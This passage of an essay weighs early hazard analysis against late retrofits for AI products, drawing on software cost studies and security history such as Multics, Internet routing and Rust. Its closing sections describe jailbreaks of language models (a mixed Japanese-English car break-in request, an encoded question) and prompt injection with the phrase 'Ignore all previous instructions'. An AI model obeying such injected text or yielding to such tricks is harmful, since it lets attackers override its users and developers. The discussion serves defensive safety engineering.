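- protected characteristics such as age and disability;
- the assets that could be lost.

Analysts have to consider each category even if they expect no danger there. Khlaaf also wants a separate assessment for each intended use, since the same fault can have different consequences. For the e-mail assistant, the first envelope might cover adult office workers who use it to answer customers and suppliers, and give it access to mail and an address book but not to the web. Managing a parent's medicines would fall outside that envelope and need its own analysis.

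An envelope can make an ambiguous risk easier to discuss. People who may never agree on whether AI weakens judgement in general can still agree that an accounts clerk should not approve a payment without comparing the bank details on the invoice with those on file. The designers can then write a constraint for that task and test it.

Hazard analysis helps less when risks are unclear. Khlaaf leaves estimating a hazard's probability to other research, and the company still has to test the trained model to learn how often it proposes a wrong payment. Whether to wait for that information depends partly on how much it would cost to add a safeguard late.

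### When the model has no single purpose

The strongest doubts about early analysis concern the general-purpose models on which these applications run. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) comes from a field where dangerous system failures must be extremely rare. They think analysts can anticipate the hazards of an AI system with a specific function by examining that function and its surroundings, though this may require new methods.

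Bloomfield and Rushby suggest considering how an incompetent or malicious person might behave in a similar situation. Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that learned from conversations with the public. In less than a day, hostile users had taught it to produce racist messages, and the company shut it down. Bloomfield and Rushby say Microsoft should have anticipated this. An analyst could have asked what such users would try to teach a newcomer who repeated whatever they said.

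For a large language model, analysts would have to consider every function people might ask it to perform and every setting in which they might use it. Protections inside the model would have to be just as general. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the model may need stronger assurance than any single application because it will face more demands, even though assurance is harder to provide for the model. They also find that AI systems often have no explicit functional requirements, so assessors have no basis for judging them. Their research agenda begins with new methods of hazard analysis, so they regard the problem as unsolved but not hopeless.

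A company can limit a particular deployment even when nobody can list everything the underlying model might do. A medical advice service, for example, should be unable to request instructions for making chemical weapons from its model. If the surrounding code prevents the model from running or sending programs, the e-mail company does not need to know whether the model can write malicious software. The company still needs to analyse what the model can read, what it can change and where its output can go.

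This reply depends on enforcing the limits. The IBM developers often tried to do so with written instructions to the model, but one complained that these were not really constraints because an agent could break them. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards outside the model, ideally in conventional software that engineers can verify. Such a guard can easily compare an address with an approved list. Recognising that a letter concerns a patient's medicine is harder and may require another AI model, which can also make mistakes. If that model misses the letter, the assistant will be working outside its envelope without anyone knowing.

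Someone must also take responsibility for the analysis. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know every application, and the company that builds an application may know little about how the model was trained. Bloomfield and Rushby call for an engineering process to adjust the model's behaviour and provide assurance for it once its application is known. Unless the companies agree who does what, each can assume that the other has dealt with a hazard. Hazards can be left unaddressed even inside one firm. One of the IBM developers depended on a tool with a security flaw, but the team responsible for the tool did not consider the flaw a priority, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround.

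A deployment is hardest to limit when the company is selling a general-purpose product. People use a chatbot for almost anything, so its developer has no single task to base the limits on. The developer can still name losses that no legitimate use would justify, such as those from a chemical attack, and restrict the model accordingly. Harms that depend on the user are much harder to address. A student who asks the chatbot to solve an equation may lose practice that a retired engineer asking the same question does not need. The developer cannot tell from the equation which of them is asking, so it would have to ask who wants the answer and why, or offer the student a separate product.

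## What late safeguards cost

Making a chatbot ask people why they want an answer is a small design decision before launch, but once millions of people are used to immediate answers, adding the question may drive customers away. Supporters of early hazard analysis generalise from cases like this, arguing that designers make most decisions affecting safety early in a project and that correcting a bad one later costs many times more. The second claim has better evidence than the first, but the cost of correction varies greatly between kinds of system.

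### Where the 75 percent figure comes from

Hendrycks and Mazeika took their figure of about 75 percent from *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, which F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller wrote for the US Department of Defense in 1984. Fleming and Leveson cite the same report for 80 percent. Hendrycks and Mazeika call their figure an estimate that combines findings from several technologies. Fleming and Leveson show theirs on a slide beside two curves, which show designers' ability to influence cost and performance falling and the cost of design changes rising. Neither pair explains what counts as a safety decision, and the percentage would change depending on whether the choice of an engine counted as one decision or several hundred.

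Similar figures were in use before 1984. Leveson's 70 to 90 percent dates from 1980, and NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) repeats that range. NASA's "early" decisions include those made at the concept stage and while engineers define requirements and design the architecture. Counting more phases as early makes it easier to reach 80 percent.

The figure is probably best read as the judgement of experienced practitioners. Leveson (2012) dedicates *Engineering a Safer World* partly to C. O. Miller, presumably the same man, as one of the American engineers who created system safety. He would have known a great deal about aircraft projects and also had a professional interest in early safety work.

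Even an exact count would not show how much early analysis achieves, because designers can easily reverse some early decisions and may make others before anyone has the knowledge to make them well. Project managers make a similar claim about money, that 80 percent of a system's lifetime cost is already settled by the time of the preliminary design review, a formal check before detailed design. Acquisition Talk's *Are 80 percent of lifecycle costs predestined by PDR?* (2020) traces this claim back to at least the 1970s and doubts it, because design changes and better business methods can still reduce costs afterwards. It adds that even models based on the economist Armen Alchian's actual cost data for aircraft production in the Second World War were wrong by 25 percent on average. The article also exempts software projects, whose developers release a basic product and keep improving it. That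 exemption fits the ordinary code in an e-mail assistant better than it fits the language model, which developers produce in one long and expensive training run.

### Boehm's curve and later software projects

The best-known evidence that late repairs cost more comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm. In the 1970s he plotted the relative cost of correcting a software error against the phase in which engineers found it, using figures from large projects at companies including IBM, GTE and his employer, TRW. On a large project, an error in the requirements could cost about 100 times as much to correct once the software was in use as at the start. By then engineers also had to revise specifications, manuals and training material, and each change had to pass a more formal approval process.

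People often quote the factor of 100 without Boehm's qualification. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), he gave a factor of about four to six for smaller, less formal projects. Twenty years later, he and Victor Basili put it at about five for small, non-critical systems. They added that a good architecture lowers the factor even in large systems, because it confines most repairs to small, self-contained modules.

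In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Tim Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in 171 more recent software projects, dating from 2006 to 2014. The teams followed a process in which engineers log the time they spend on each task and review their work often. Under Boehm's curve, issues should have taken much longer to resolve when engineers left them until a later phase, but Menzies and colleagues found no consistent or substantial increase. They suggest that the effect may be confined to older projects or to certain kinds of project.

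This is strong evidence against treating Boehm's curve as a law of all software. But teams that review their work so often may catch their worst mistakes before much else depends on them, so the result may not extend to careless teams. The study also measured only engineers' time, not the harm a defect does to users. Stopping the e-mail assistant from sending letters to unapproved addresses might take a programmer ten minutes, whether before launch or a year later. But a year after launch, the assistant would already have sent clinic letters to those addresses.

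### Early mistakes at an aerospace firm

Aircraft are harder to change than most software. Tan, Otto and Wood (2017), in *A Comparison of Design Decisions Made Early and Late in Development*, studied two programmes to develop unmanned aircraft at a large aerospace firm. The programmes took seven years and 275 person-years of work. The researchers went through 264 change requests, failure reports and review documents and found 58 defects, or cases where the design missed a requirement. They worked with the firm's engineers to trace each defect to the decision that caused it. In one case, the chosen payload was too heavy for the aircraft's required range.

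Tan and colleagues measured rework by counting the work activities that engineers had to repeat. The count does not measure financial cost or how long each activity took. For errors made before the firm settled on the basic concept, they compared the actual rework with the rework needed if the firm had discovered the error immediately.

| When engineers found a concept-stage error | Rework, compared with finding it immediately |
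|---|---|
| During detailed design | 2.9 times as much |
| After the design was final, during testing | 15.1 times as much |
| After approval for production | 12.0 times as much |

The last figure is probably lower because the firm permanently left nine of the 58 defects in place, as they were too expensive to fix. Thirteen of the other 49 required the firm to have the aircraft recertified.

In the abstract, Tan and colleagues write that early changes cost five times as much as later ones, but in the introduction and conclusion they give the factor as 13, and they do not reconcile the two. They also attribute 86 percent of the cost to early decisions and take this as support for the 80 percent rule, but they count as "early" any time before the firm made the design final, a period that includes about two-thirds of all the activities in their calculation. The concept stage alone had about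 an eighth of the activities and accounted for about a third of the cost, which is still a disproportionate share but much smaller than 86 percent.

Both sides of the argument about timing can use this study because of how Tan and colleagues explain the high cost. Engineers could seldom tell that a concept-stage decision was wrong until they tested the aircraft, and by then a great deal of other work depended on it.

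A supporter of early analysis can reply that comparing the payload with the range by calculation could have revealed the conflict and saved years of misdirected work. But the firm already held formal reviews, and they caught few of the concept-stage errors in time. A supporter of learning from the built system can therefore argue that more paperwork would have achieved little, and that the firm needed to test something sooner. Tan and colleagues expect large benefits from identifying early errors sooner, which either better analysis or earlier testing could do.

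Some mistakes fall between these two cases. Before studying the firm, Tan and colleagues collected ten published examples of design defects, including London's Millennium Bridge, whose designers had not considered sideways vibration. The designers might have calculated it in advance if somebody had realised that it mattered.

The e-mail company has an advantage over an aircraft manufacturer because it can often use an existing model as a prototype. Before it trains or buys the model it intends to use, it can give an existing one 500 invented clinic letters to summarise, then count the doses missing from the summaries. The new model will make different mistakes, but if the existing one often omits doses that appear in tables, the company would learn of the problem before designing a product around medical summaries.

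### When it pays to wait

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the cost of a late repair affects the decision.

Let *c* be the cost of building a safeguard early, and *kc* the cost of adding it later. A *k* of 5 means that a retrofit costs five times as much. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, and *H* the cost of the harm it does before the retrofit is ready. A company that acts early pays *c* whether or not the hazard is real. A company that waits pays nothing if the hazard is imaginary and *kc* + *H* if it is real, so on average waiting costs *p*(*kc* + *H*). Acting early is cheaper when *c* is less than this, or in other words when

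*p* > 1 / (*k* + *H*/*c*).

If *k* is 5 and the hazard does no harm before the retrofit, adding the safeguard early has the lower expected cost when the hazard is more than 20 percent likely to be real. If the hazard does harm that costs 15 times as much as the early safeguard, the threshold drops to 5 percent.

Suppose the e-mail company has listed 40 possible hazards. It believes four are real but cannot tell which. Each safeguard takes one week to build now but would take five weeks to add later. Building all 40 now takes 40 weeks, whereas waiting and retrofitting four takes 20, so the company should wait if nobody gets hurt in the meantime. If each real hazard also does harm equivalent to 15 weeks of work, waiting leads to 20 weeks of retrofitting and harm equivalent to another 60, for a total of 80. The company should then build all 40 safeguards now, even though 36 of them will be unnecessary.

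Early safeguards may fail, however, because their designers have to guess what to guard against. Suppose they work only half the time. The company spends 40 weeks building them, but two of the four real hazards still cause harm and need retrofits that take 20 weeks each. The total is 80 weeks, the same as waiting. An early safeguard that works half the time therefore doubles the threshold, in this case from 5 percent to 10 percent.

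| Cost of a retrofit | Harm before the retrofit | Threshold if the early safeguard works | Threshold if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as early (*k* = 1) | None | Early action never saves money | Early action never saves money |
| Same as early (*k* = 1) | 15*c* | About 6 percent | About 13 percent |
| Five times as much | None | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Five times as much | 15*c* | 5 percent | 10 percent |
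| Thirteen times as much | None | About 8 percent | About 15 percent |

The rows where *k* is 1 roughly match what Menzies and colleagues found. Even in those rows, serious harm lowers the threshold to about 6 percent, and raising *k* from 1 to 5 lowers it only slightly further. The steepness of Boehm's curve therefore matters most for defects that are merely a nuisance, and hardly matters for a system that can do a lot of damage before its developers repair it.

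The result also depends on how much of the harm the company counts. If patients bear most of the harm from missing doses, the company may count only a fifth of it, or 3*c* instead of 15*c*. Its threshold for acting early is then 12.5 percent. It would save money by waiting if a hazard were 10 percent likely to be real, even though acting early would cost the company and its patients less in total. Liability law can narrow this gap by making the company pay for more of the harm.

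#### When no retrofit is possible

A company that can't add the safeguard later has to withdraw the product or leave the hazard in place. Suppose withdrawing medical summaries would cost it 60*c* in lost business, on top of 15*c* in harm. Early action is then worthwhile if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds about 1.3 percent. If the company can't withdraw the product either, as when it has published a model's weights and other people have copies, the harm continues. If that harm would total 200*c* over the years, the threshold is 0.5 percent, or 1 percent for a safeguard that works half the time.

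Hendrycks and Mazeika describe risk as a combination of the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability, divided by their ability to cope. They write that if people lost control of a very powerful AI system, the ability to cope might be zero, and the risk would then have no upper limit. In the calculation above, an unlimited loss lowers the threshold to zero, which would justify any safeguard against any conceivable catastrophe. Developers can't build every safeguard, so the calculation would no longer help them choose. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to choose problems by how much risk a solution would remove, how few people are working on them and how likely further work is to succeed.

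#### Reducing the cost of waiting

The calculation treats *p* as known, but *p* is the hardest of these values to estimate when people cannot agree on what would count as harm. The calculation also covers only when to build a safeguard, not when to look for the hazard, which usually takes much less work. Google's engineers spent about 27 hours analysing and repairing their road-closure system. An early analysis can also improve the estimates of *p*, *k* and *H* before the company has to decide whether to build a safeguard.

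The company can also pay a little early on to make a retrofit cheaper, without building the whole safeguard, as Boehm and Basili's point about architecture suggests. For example, it could route all outgoing mail through one function, so that programmers can later insert a check in a single place. If this lowers *k* from 5 to 2, it saves 3*c* whenever a retrofit is needed. For a hazard with a 10 percent chance of being real, the preparation is worth up to 0.3*c*. It may be worth more if one function serves several possible safeguards, or if a quicker retrofit shortens the time the hazard does harm.

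### Cheap and costly changes to AI systems

AI developers publish little about the cost of changing a system late, so it is easier to rank the changes by cost than to estimate what each one costs.

Removing a permission is among the easiest safeguards to add after launch, because the programming takes about as long then as it would have before. The rest of the burden falls on customers who relied on that access.

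A filter is also easy to install, because it can run outside the model without any change to the training. Once installed, it has to use computing to examine every message, and it will block some legitimate ones. OpenAI's new monitoring system requires 20 percent extra computing, which is one of the few published figures for a late safeguard.

These running costs fit a general warning in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Marais, Dulac and Leveson, 2004) that redundancy and protection systems are among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety. The claim rests on Leveson's earlier book *Safeware* and concerns engineering in general. Marais and colleagues would rather eliminate hazards or make them much less likely, for example by using colour coding and connectors that fit together only one way to prevent wiring mistakes. Such connectors cost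 very little when a manufacturer is ordering parts, but replacing the plugs in 10,000 finished machines would be a large job. Their preferred methods also include monitoring and interlocks, which are devices that prevent an action until conditions are safe. Developers can sometimes add both to a finished AI system, so late safeguards are not necessarily poor.

Further post-training takes more work than adding a filter, mainly because of the testing that follows. If the company trains its model to mention every dose, the summaries may become too long, or the model may start to report doses that are not in the letter, so the pharmacist has to check the summaries again. But the developers can do this work while customers keep using the old version.

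Changing the pre-training data is expensive once the model has been trained, because the model has already learned from it. A developer who finds private letters in the data can delete the files in minutes, but that does not change the trained model. Post-training can teach the model not to repeat the letters, though the model may retain some of what it learned from them. To be sure that the model never learned from the letters, the developer has to pre-train it again without them. The developer then has to repeat post-training, run new tests, and have every product that uses the old model switched to the new one.

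Some late changes are impossible because the necessary evidence no longer exists. The electronics of the Chinook Mk 3 helicopter, another of Tan and colleagues' ten examples, could not be certified because nobody could verify how the software operated. An AI developer that keeps no record of where its training data came from can face a similar problem. If a hospital asks years later whether the data included its patients' letters, the developer may be unable to answer. Listing the sources during data collection would have taken little work compared with reconstructing the list afterwards.

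"Architecture" can refer to the model or to the product around it, and the costs of changing them differ. A new model architecture usually requires a new pre-training run. The e-mail company can split its assistant into two components without one, mostly through ordinary programming. The larger expense comes from everyone who relies on the old design. If 300 companies have connected their software to the assistant, each may need to change its code, and the e-mail company can't do that work for them or set their deadlines. The cost of a late change therefore depends heavily on how many other organisations have to take part, which is one reason securing the routing of Internet traffic has been so slow and expensive.

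## What computer and network security shows

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. It had been protecting its secrets by running separate machines or by clearing every user to the level of the most secret file. Anderson (1972) estimated in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that these arrangements cost about $100 million a year. He was writing for a panel of specialists the Air Force had asked to plan a better solution.

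Sharing a computer would allow a spy to sit at a terminal as a legitimate user and run his own programs. The makers of commercial operating systems, the programs that control a computer and divide it among its users, had planned only for accidents. Their controls limited the effects of mistakes but could not stop someone who set out to defeat them. Anderson concluded that if designers do not build security into a system from the start, they have little chance of adding it later. He based this partly on earlier attempts to do so.

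### Why penetrate and patch leaves unknown flaws

Penetrate and patch means attacking a finished system, repairing the flaws the attack reveals, and repeating the process. Bliss and colleagues describe this as a normal way of running software, and give the example of "Patch Tuesday", the day when Microsoft has for years issued batches of repairs. In Anderson's time, groups called tiger teams carried out the attacks.

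A tiger team finds a flaw when it breaks into a system, but it learns much less when it fails, because a more skilful team might have succeeded. Anderson wrote that after an unsuccessful attack, the security of the system is unknown. Nobody had faced this difficulty at the time, since every team he knew of had broken in.

He described one large system that its manufacturer and a customer had repaired after a successful attack. They made more than 250 changes to the operating system, and the repairs and testing took 10 to 15 person-years of work over six months. A second team then broke in with less than a week of one person's work. The panel used such experience to estimate what different remedies would achieve:

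| Remedy | Cost for each system | Cost to an attacker of breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5 million to $2.5 million | At least $100,000 |
| Redesign and rebuild | $10 million | Attack blocked |

By these estimates, spending half a million dollars on repairs would raise an attacker's costs by $5,000. The table is better evidence against patching than for redesign, because the panel was arguing for a research programme and the last row is a prediction about a system that nobody had built.

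Patches also tend to be too narrow. *Security Mindset*, a post by a professional security tester with more than 20 years' experience, describes a client whose website had the same weakness every year. An attacker could type a small program into a form, and other visitors' browsers would run it when the site later displayed it. After each test, the client added a filter for the text the tester had just used, so the next year he used different text. The proper fix was to encode everything the site displayed, so that browsers would show it as text instead of running it.

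The tester adds that the software industry took a long time, and tried many remedies that failed, before it understood that this was the right repair. Designers of early websites could have listed "a visitor runs a stranger's program" as a hazard, but they might well have chosen a filter too. Engineers learned from failures in use which safeguard to design into later websites.

Anderson allowed one exception to his conclusion. The Air Force could make some existing computers reasonably safe by restricting their use, in effect setting a narrow operating envelope for a system that was unsafe in general use. If users could only query a database and could not write programs, they would have few ways to attack the operating system underneath. The Air Force would still have to trust the people who built the system, any of whom could leave a hidden way in.

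### Least privilege and complete mediation

For general use, the panel proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program. The monitor must resist tampering, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to examine completely. The Honeywell operating system GCOS III failed the last two conditions. It suspended its memory checks while most of its own code was running, and it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

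Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing protection, two of which are directly relevant to the timing of hazard analysis.

Least privilege means giving every program and user only the access needed for the job. A designer can follow this at the start by granting permissions one at a time. If the e-mail company instead gives its assistant access to the whole mailbox, engineers who want to reduce that access two years later have to find out which features rely on it. They may discover that the meeting planner reads old invoices to find clients' addresses, a dependency nobody had documented.

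Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, crash recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier check. If a colleague shares a folder with the assistant's user and later withdraws permission, an assistant that relies on the stored result will go on reading the folder. Unless all requests already pass through one point, engineers who add the check later have to find every path to every object, and any path they miss will remain unchecked.

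A third principle, fail-safe defaults, explains why late filters so often fail unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that systems forbid everything not expressly allowed. If the company leaves a supplier off a list of approved recipients, the user complains and someone corrects the list, but if it leaves a thief off a list of blocked recipients, the letter goes out and nobody complains.

Saltzer and Schroeder call their principles warnings, not absolute rules. They acknowledge that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and that people had found ways around the controls even in systems designed for security. Following the principles should leave fewer and less serious flaws, but the owners still have to find and repair those that remain.

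### Internet routing

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about where to send traffic. For example, a hospital's network that holds a block of addresses announces to its neighbour that traffic for those addresses should come to it. The neighbour announces to other networks that it can reach the hospital in one step, and each network that passes the route on adds a step. A distant network may receive several routes, and it usually chooses the shortest.

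*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) explains that BGP does not check who is making an announcement. Another network can claim the hospital's addresses as its own. Networks closer to the impostor than to the hospital will then send the hospital's traffic to the impostor, which can inspect it, discard it or pass it on. Operators also do this by accident, and one such mistake sent domestic American traffic to China and back.

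Replacing the protocol would be very expensive, so engineers added a system of certificates called the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The hospital publishes a signed record, a route-origin authorisation, which names the network that may announce its addresses. A network that receives the impostor's announcement can compare it with the record and reject the route because the names differ. The Internet Society's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* calls this the best defence against accidental diversions. But it works only if the hospital publishes the record and other networks reject announcements that conflict with it.

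More than a decade after engineers published the design, the first action is well advanced. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the registry that allocates Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports that 60.3 percent of routes for IPv4, the older address system, matched a record in February 2026, while 37.7 percent had no record and 2.0 percent conflicted with one. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) reports a new high of 67.43 percent of 1,580,470 routes on 29 June, based on a count by the network operator Hurricane Electric. The two counts come from different monitors, so the difference between them does not measure growth since February.

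The second action is much less common than the first. APNIC put the rate at which networks reject invalid routes at 26.6 percent worldwide, 61.3 percent in the region that includes the United States, and 13.2 percent in its own region. The real protection may be somewhat greater, because a network that does no checking never receives a false route that its provider has already rejected.

Even if every network published its records and checked routes against them, an impostor could still forge the rest of the route by announcing that it is one step away from the hospital when the two have no connection. The forged route would pass the check because it ends at the right network, and some traffic would follow it. Engineers have designed another record in which a network lists its providers, so that others can check more of the path. Only 556 networks had published one by the end of 2025, up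 from 87 a year earlier. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 344,209 of the older route-origin authorisations at the same date.

This retrofit is slow partly because the network that does the checking bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to whoever holds the addresses. Progress can be quick when a few organisations control a large share of the routes. According to the network-monitoring company Kentik, a surge of new Chinese records raised coverage in the APNIC region from 55 to 77 percent.

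### Memory safety and Android

Many of the most serious software flaws come from the choice of programming language. In C and C++, a programmer can reserve space for 20 characters and then mistakenly let the program copy in 30. The extra ten overwrite whatever is next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow. If that memory holds the address of the next instruction to run, an attacker can choose the ten characters so that the computer runs something else.

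Williams-King and colleagues report that errors of this general kind, called memory-safety errors, account for about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities reported each year. Engineers have spent decades adding defences to programs written in these languages. One defence prevents the computer from running anything stored in an area meant for data, but attackers then learned to redirect the program's own instructions. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that no added defence has withstood continued attack, and that the only lasting remedies are to prove the code correct, which is very hard, or to use another language.

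Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Python prevent these errors in normal use. Rust's compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, rejects code that could break the memory rules unless the programmer marks it "unsafe". The programmer can still make other mistakes, such as sending a letter to the wrong person, but copying 30 characters into a space for 20 will no longer let an attacker take control.

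Developers can also make this choice in the middle of a system's life, as Google did with Android, its operating system for phones. Google began to write much of its new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, without rewriting its old C and C++ code. Jeff Vander Stoep of Google reported in *Rust in Android* (November 2025) that memory-safety errors had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 percent. He estimated that Rust code had about a thousandth as many of these errors per line as the company's C and C++ code. These are Google's own figures, and programmers may have used Rust for different kinds of work, but a thousandfold difference would remain large even if these factors biased the estimate considerably.

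Google could leave the old code alone because its engineers had found that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code. Older code has fewer left, since people have had years to find and repair them. Google therefore chose the language late for Android as a whole but early for each new component. AI developers can likewise make design changes between one model and the next, while it is still early for the new model.

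### Web encryption and OpenBSD

Web encryption is a clear example of a retrofit that became widespread. Early websites sent pages and passwords as plain text, which anyone along the route could read. In the mid-1990s engineers added a layer that encrypts the connection and checks the website's identity. Adoption was slow for 20 years. According to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that began issuing free certificates at the end of 2015, less than 40 percent of page loads were encrypted at that time, compared with 81 percent in February 2020. Free certificates, software that renewed them automatically, and browsers that labelled unencrypted pages "not secure" all contributed to the rise.

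The main difference from routing was that a website could adopt encryption without waiting for thousands of other networks. A hospital that encrypts its website protects its visitors the same day, because their browsers already support encryption. Encrypted and unencrypted websites could also operate side by side, so they did not all have to switch on the same date.

Encryption also reduces the damage from false routes. A network that diverts the hospital's traffic can still block it, but usually can't read it. Engineers were therefore able to protect the contents of messages without first repairing the routing. But the delay in adopting encryption left people exposed, since for years they sent readable passwords across the web.

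Finding and repairing flaws one at a time can also improve a system, if its maintainers keep at it. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied seven and a half years of reported vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. They found that 62 percent of these vulnerabilities had already been present in the first version they examined. People reported these old flaws less often as the years passed, which suggests that fewer remained.

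The number of old flaws fell slowly, and half survived for at least 2.6 years after the study's starting point. Ozment and Schechter found a statistically strong fall in reports, though this could also mean that fewer people were looking. Their result contradicts any claim that late repair never makes a system more secure, but it supports Anderson's narrower point that nobody can tell from a run of repairs how many flaws remain.

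### AI-assisted bug finding

In 2026, AI made the search for flaws much cheaper. In April, Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* described a 27-year-old flaw that the company's new model had found in OpenBSD, which let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The flaw was therefore present throughout Ozment and Schechter's study, in a system that skilled people were carefully examining. Anthropic says that about a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen more findings. In 1972, Anderson allowed up to a month of a specialist's time to find and exploit a single flaw.

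Repairing vulnerabilities did not become easier as quickly as finding them did. Anthropic said at the time that more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found, across all the software it examined, were still unpatched. Someone has to confirm each report, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and get users to install it. A model can help write the repair, but it cannot install that repair on, for example, a hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

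Easier searching therefore strengthens the case for late repair in some situations and weakens it in others. Maintainers who act quickly can fix flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden for years. But attackers can run similar models, so an unrepaired flaw is likely to do harm sooner. In the earlier calculation of when to wait, AI may lower the cost of a retrofit but increase the harm that occurs before the retrofit is ready. Only the second effect applies to software that nobody updates. For new software, developers can use the same tools to look for flaws before release, when no customer has to install a fix.

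### Multics and the price of security

Multics, an operating system conceived in 1965, shows the benefits and limits of early attention to security. Its designers expected customers with conflicting interests to share one large computer, so they made security a main goal from the beginning. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) looked back at an attack on Multics that they had carried out for the Air Force in the 1970s.

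"Thirty Years Later: Lessons from the Multics Security Evaluation" reports essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems. The designers wrote Multics largely in PL/I, which requires programmers to state the maximum length of a piece of text. The hardware blocked data from being run as instructions. Multics also arranged memory so that an overflow would usually run into unused space, not into the record of which instruction came next. These choices made buffer overflows rare and hard to exploit, though not impossible.

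Karger and Schell broke into Multics anyway. They planted a hidden entrance in the system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Honeywell developed it, and confirmed that the copy Honeywell then delivered to the Pentagon contained the entrance. They hinted at it in their 1974 report, but nobody found it until about a year later. They concluded that Multics was safer than its competitors but unsuitable for a setting where strangers could use it, unless it was rebuilt around a small core that people could verify.

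The early design of Multics did make later repairs easier. Honeywell added stricter access controls after the attack, and in 1985 the improved version passed a demanding government evaluation. The company shipped the controls to every customer, so programmers had to make their Multics software work with them. Other manufacturers sold similar controls as an option, and many programmers did not know they existed. Karger and Schell add that those systems were also badly structured for security, which made the additions awkward.

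Multics nevertheless had little commercial success. Unix took many of its ideas from Multics and spread much further. Unix and its descendants came to rely on C. Multics also needed large and expensive computers, so security alone does not explain its limited success. Karger and Schell report that manufacturers claim customers will not pay for highly secure systems, while customers reply that nobody has offered them one in a mainstream product.

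High assurance is expensive. Williams-King and colleagues cite a NASA program of 400,000 lines, on which the agency spent $30 million a year to reach about one error per 100,000 lines, or around four in total. At the rate they give for ordinary professional software, a program of that length would contain between 6,000 and 20,000 errors. Few companies could spend that much on an e-mail assistant, and a competitor with a less carefully built product might win the market first.

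So a company that wants security from the start has to choose where to put its effort. Multics' rule on the length of text took little work once the designers had chosen the language, and a rule that incoming mail may not set the recipient is similarly easy to add to the assistant. Verifying every line of either system would take much more work.

### Williams-King's analogies with AI

Williams-King and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating the history of computer security. They compare efforts to secure Internet routing with safety fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model on examples of harmful requests and suitable responses. In both cases, engineers add protection to a system that others built for another purpose. A model can act on far more inputs than the added training can cover, so gaps remain.

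In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to explain in Japanese which tools someone would need to break into a car. When the same Japanese question also asked for a reply in English, the model suggested a hammer, a crowbar and a screwdriver. Williams-King and colleagues suspect that its safety training had covered each language separately but not a mixture of the two. The harm is slight, because the Japanese wording actually asks about breaking a car, and the model answered that question. In another test, a smaller model answered an encoded question that it would otherwise have refused, but the reply was mostly nonsense. Both models are old, and later training may have closed these gaps. The argument is that users will find others, as the website tester did each year.

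The comparison with routing is less convincing when it comes to how hard a design is to replace. Replacing routing is hard because tens of thousands of networks would have to change together, whereas a developer can train a new model to replace its own without asking anyone. The comparison fits better where many organisations depend on the same convention, such as a common way for AI agents to exchange requests with other companies' software. If that convention does not record who authorised a request, adding the information later could be nearly as slow as securing BGP.

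Williams-King and colleagues also compare prompt injection with memory corruption. In a buffer overflow, characters that should have been data end up controlling the computer, much as a line from a newsletter ends up directing the assistant in a prompt injection. From September 2022 to July 2024, people could often get past the developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models by writing "Ignore all previous instructions". They predict that attackers will keep succeeding until developers adopt more principled defences, ideally with proofs or calculated limits on the probability of harm. They concede that such proofs are hard to write when the goal involves something as vague as human intentions.

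#### No firm boundary between instructions and data

The analogy with memory corruption is useful, but it also shows why AI has no equivalent of Rust yet. A buffer overflow breaks a rule that the programmer could have stated exactly, such as that this text may occupy only these 20 spaces, and a compiler can enforce such a rule. A language model has to read the newsletter to summarise it, and it processes the newsletter's words and the user's request in the same way. It has no counterpart to the Multics hardware that prevented data from being run as instructions.

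The distinction is not always clear to people either. If a user asks the assistant to "do what the accountant's e-mail says", the e-mail is supposed to contain instructions. Developers can train a model to give some sources priority over others, and OpenAI introduced a method for doing this in 2024. Williams-King and colleagues say, however, that attackers could still exploit the confusion.

Developers can instead put the boundary outside the model, as in the divided e-mail assistant. Other agent architectures apply the same idea more broadly. This resembles web encryption, which protects messages without fixing the routing beneath them. Williams-King and colleagues accept that engineers can sometimes retrofit security by building a protected layer on top.

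#### Repairs that affect other behaviour

When a programmer corrects the length check in a program, other people can read the changed lines and work out what else they might affect, though they sometimes miss something. But training a model to resist a particular attack changes many of its internal numbers at once. Nobody can tell from reading those changes that the model still reports doses correctly, so the pharmacist has to check the summaries again.

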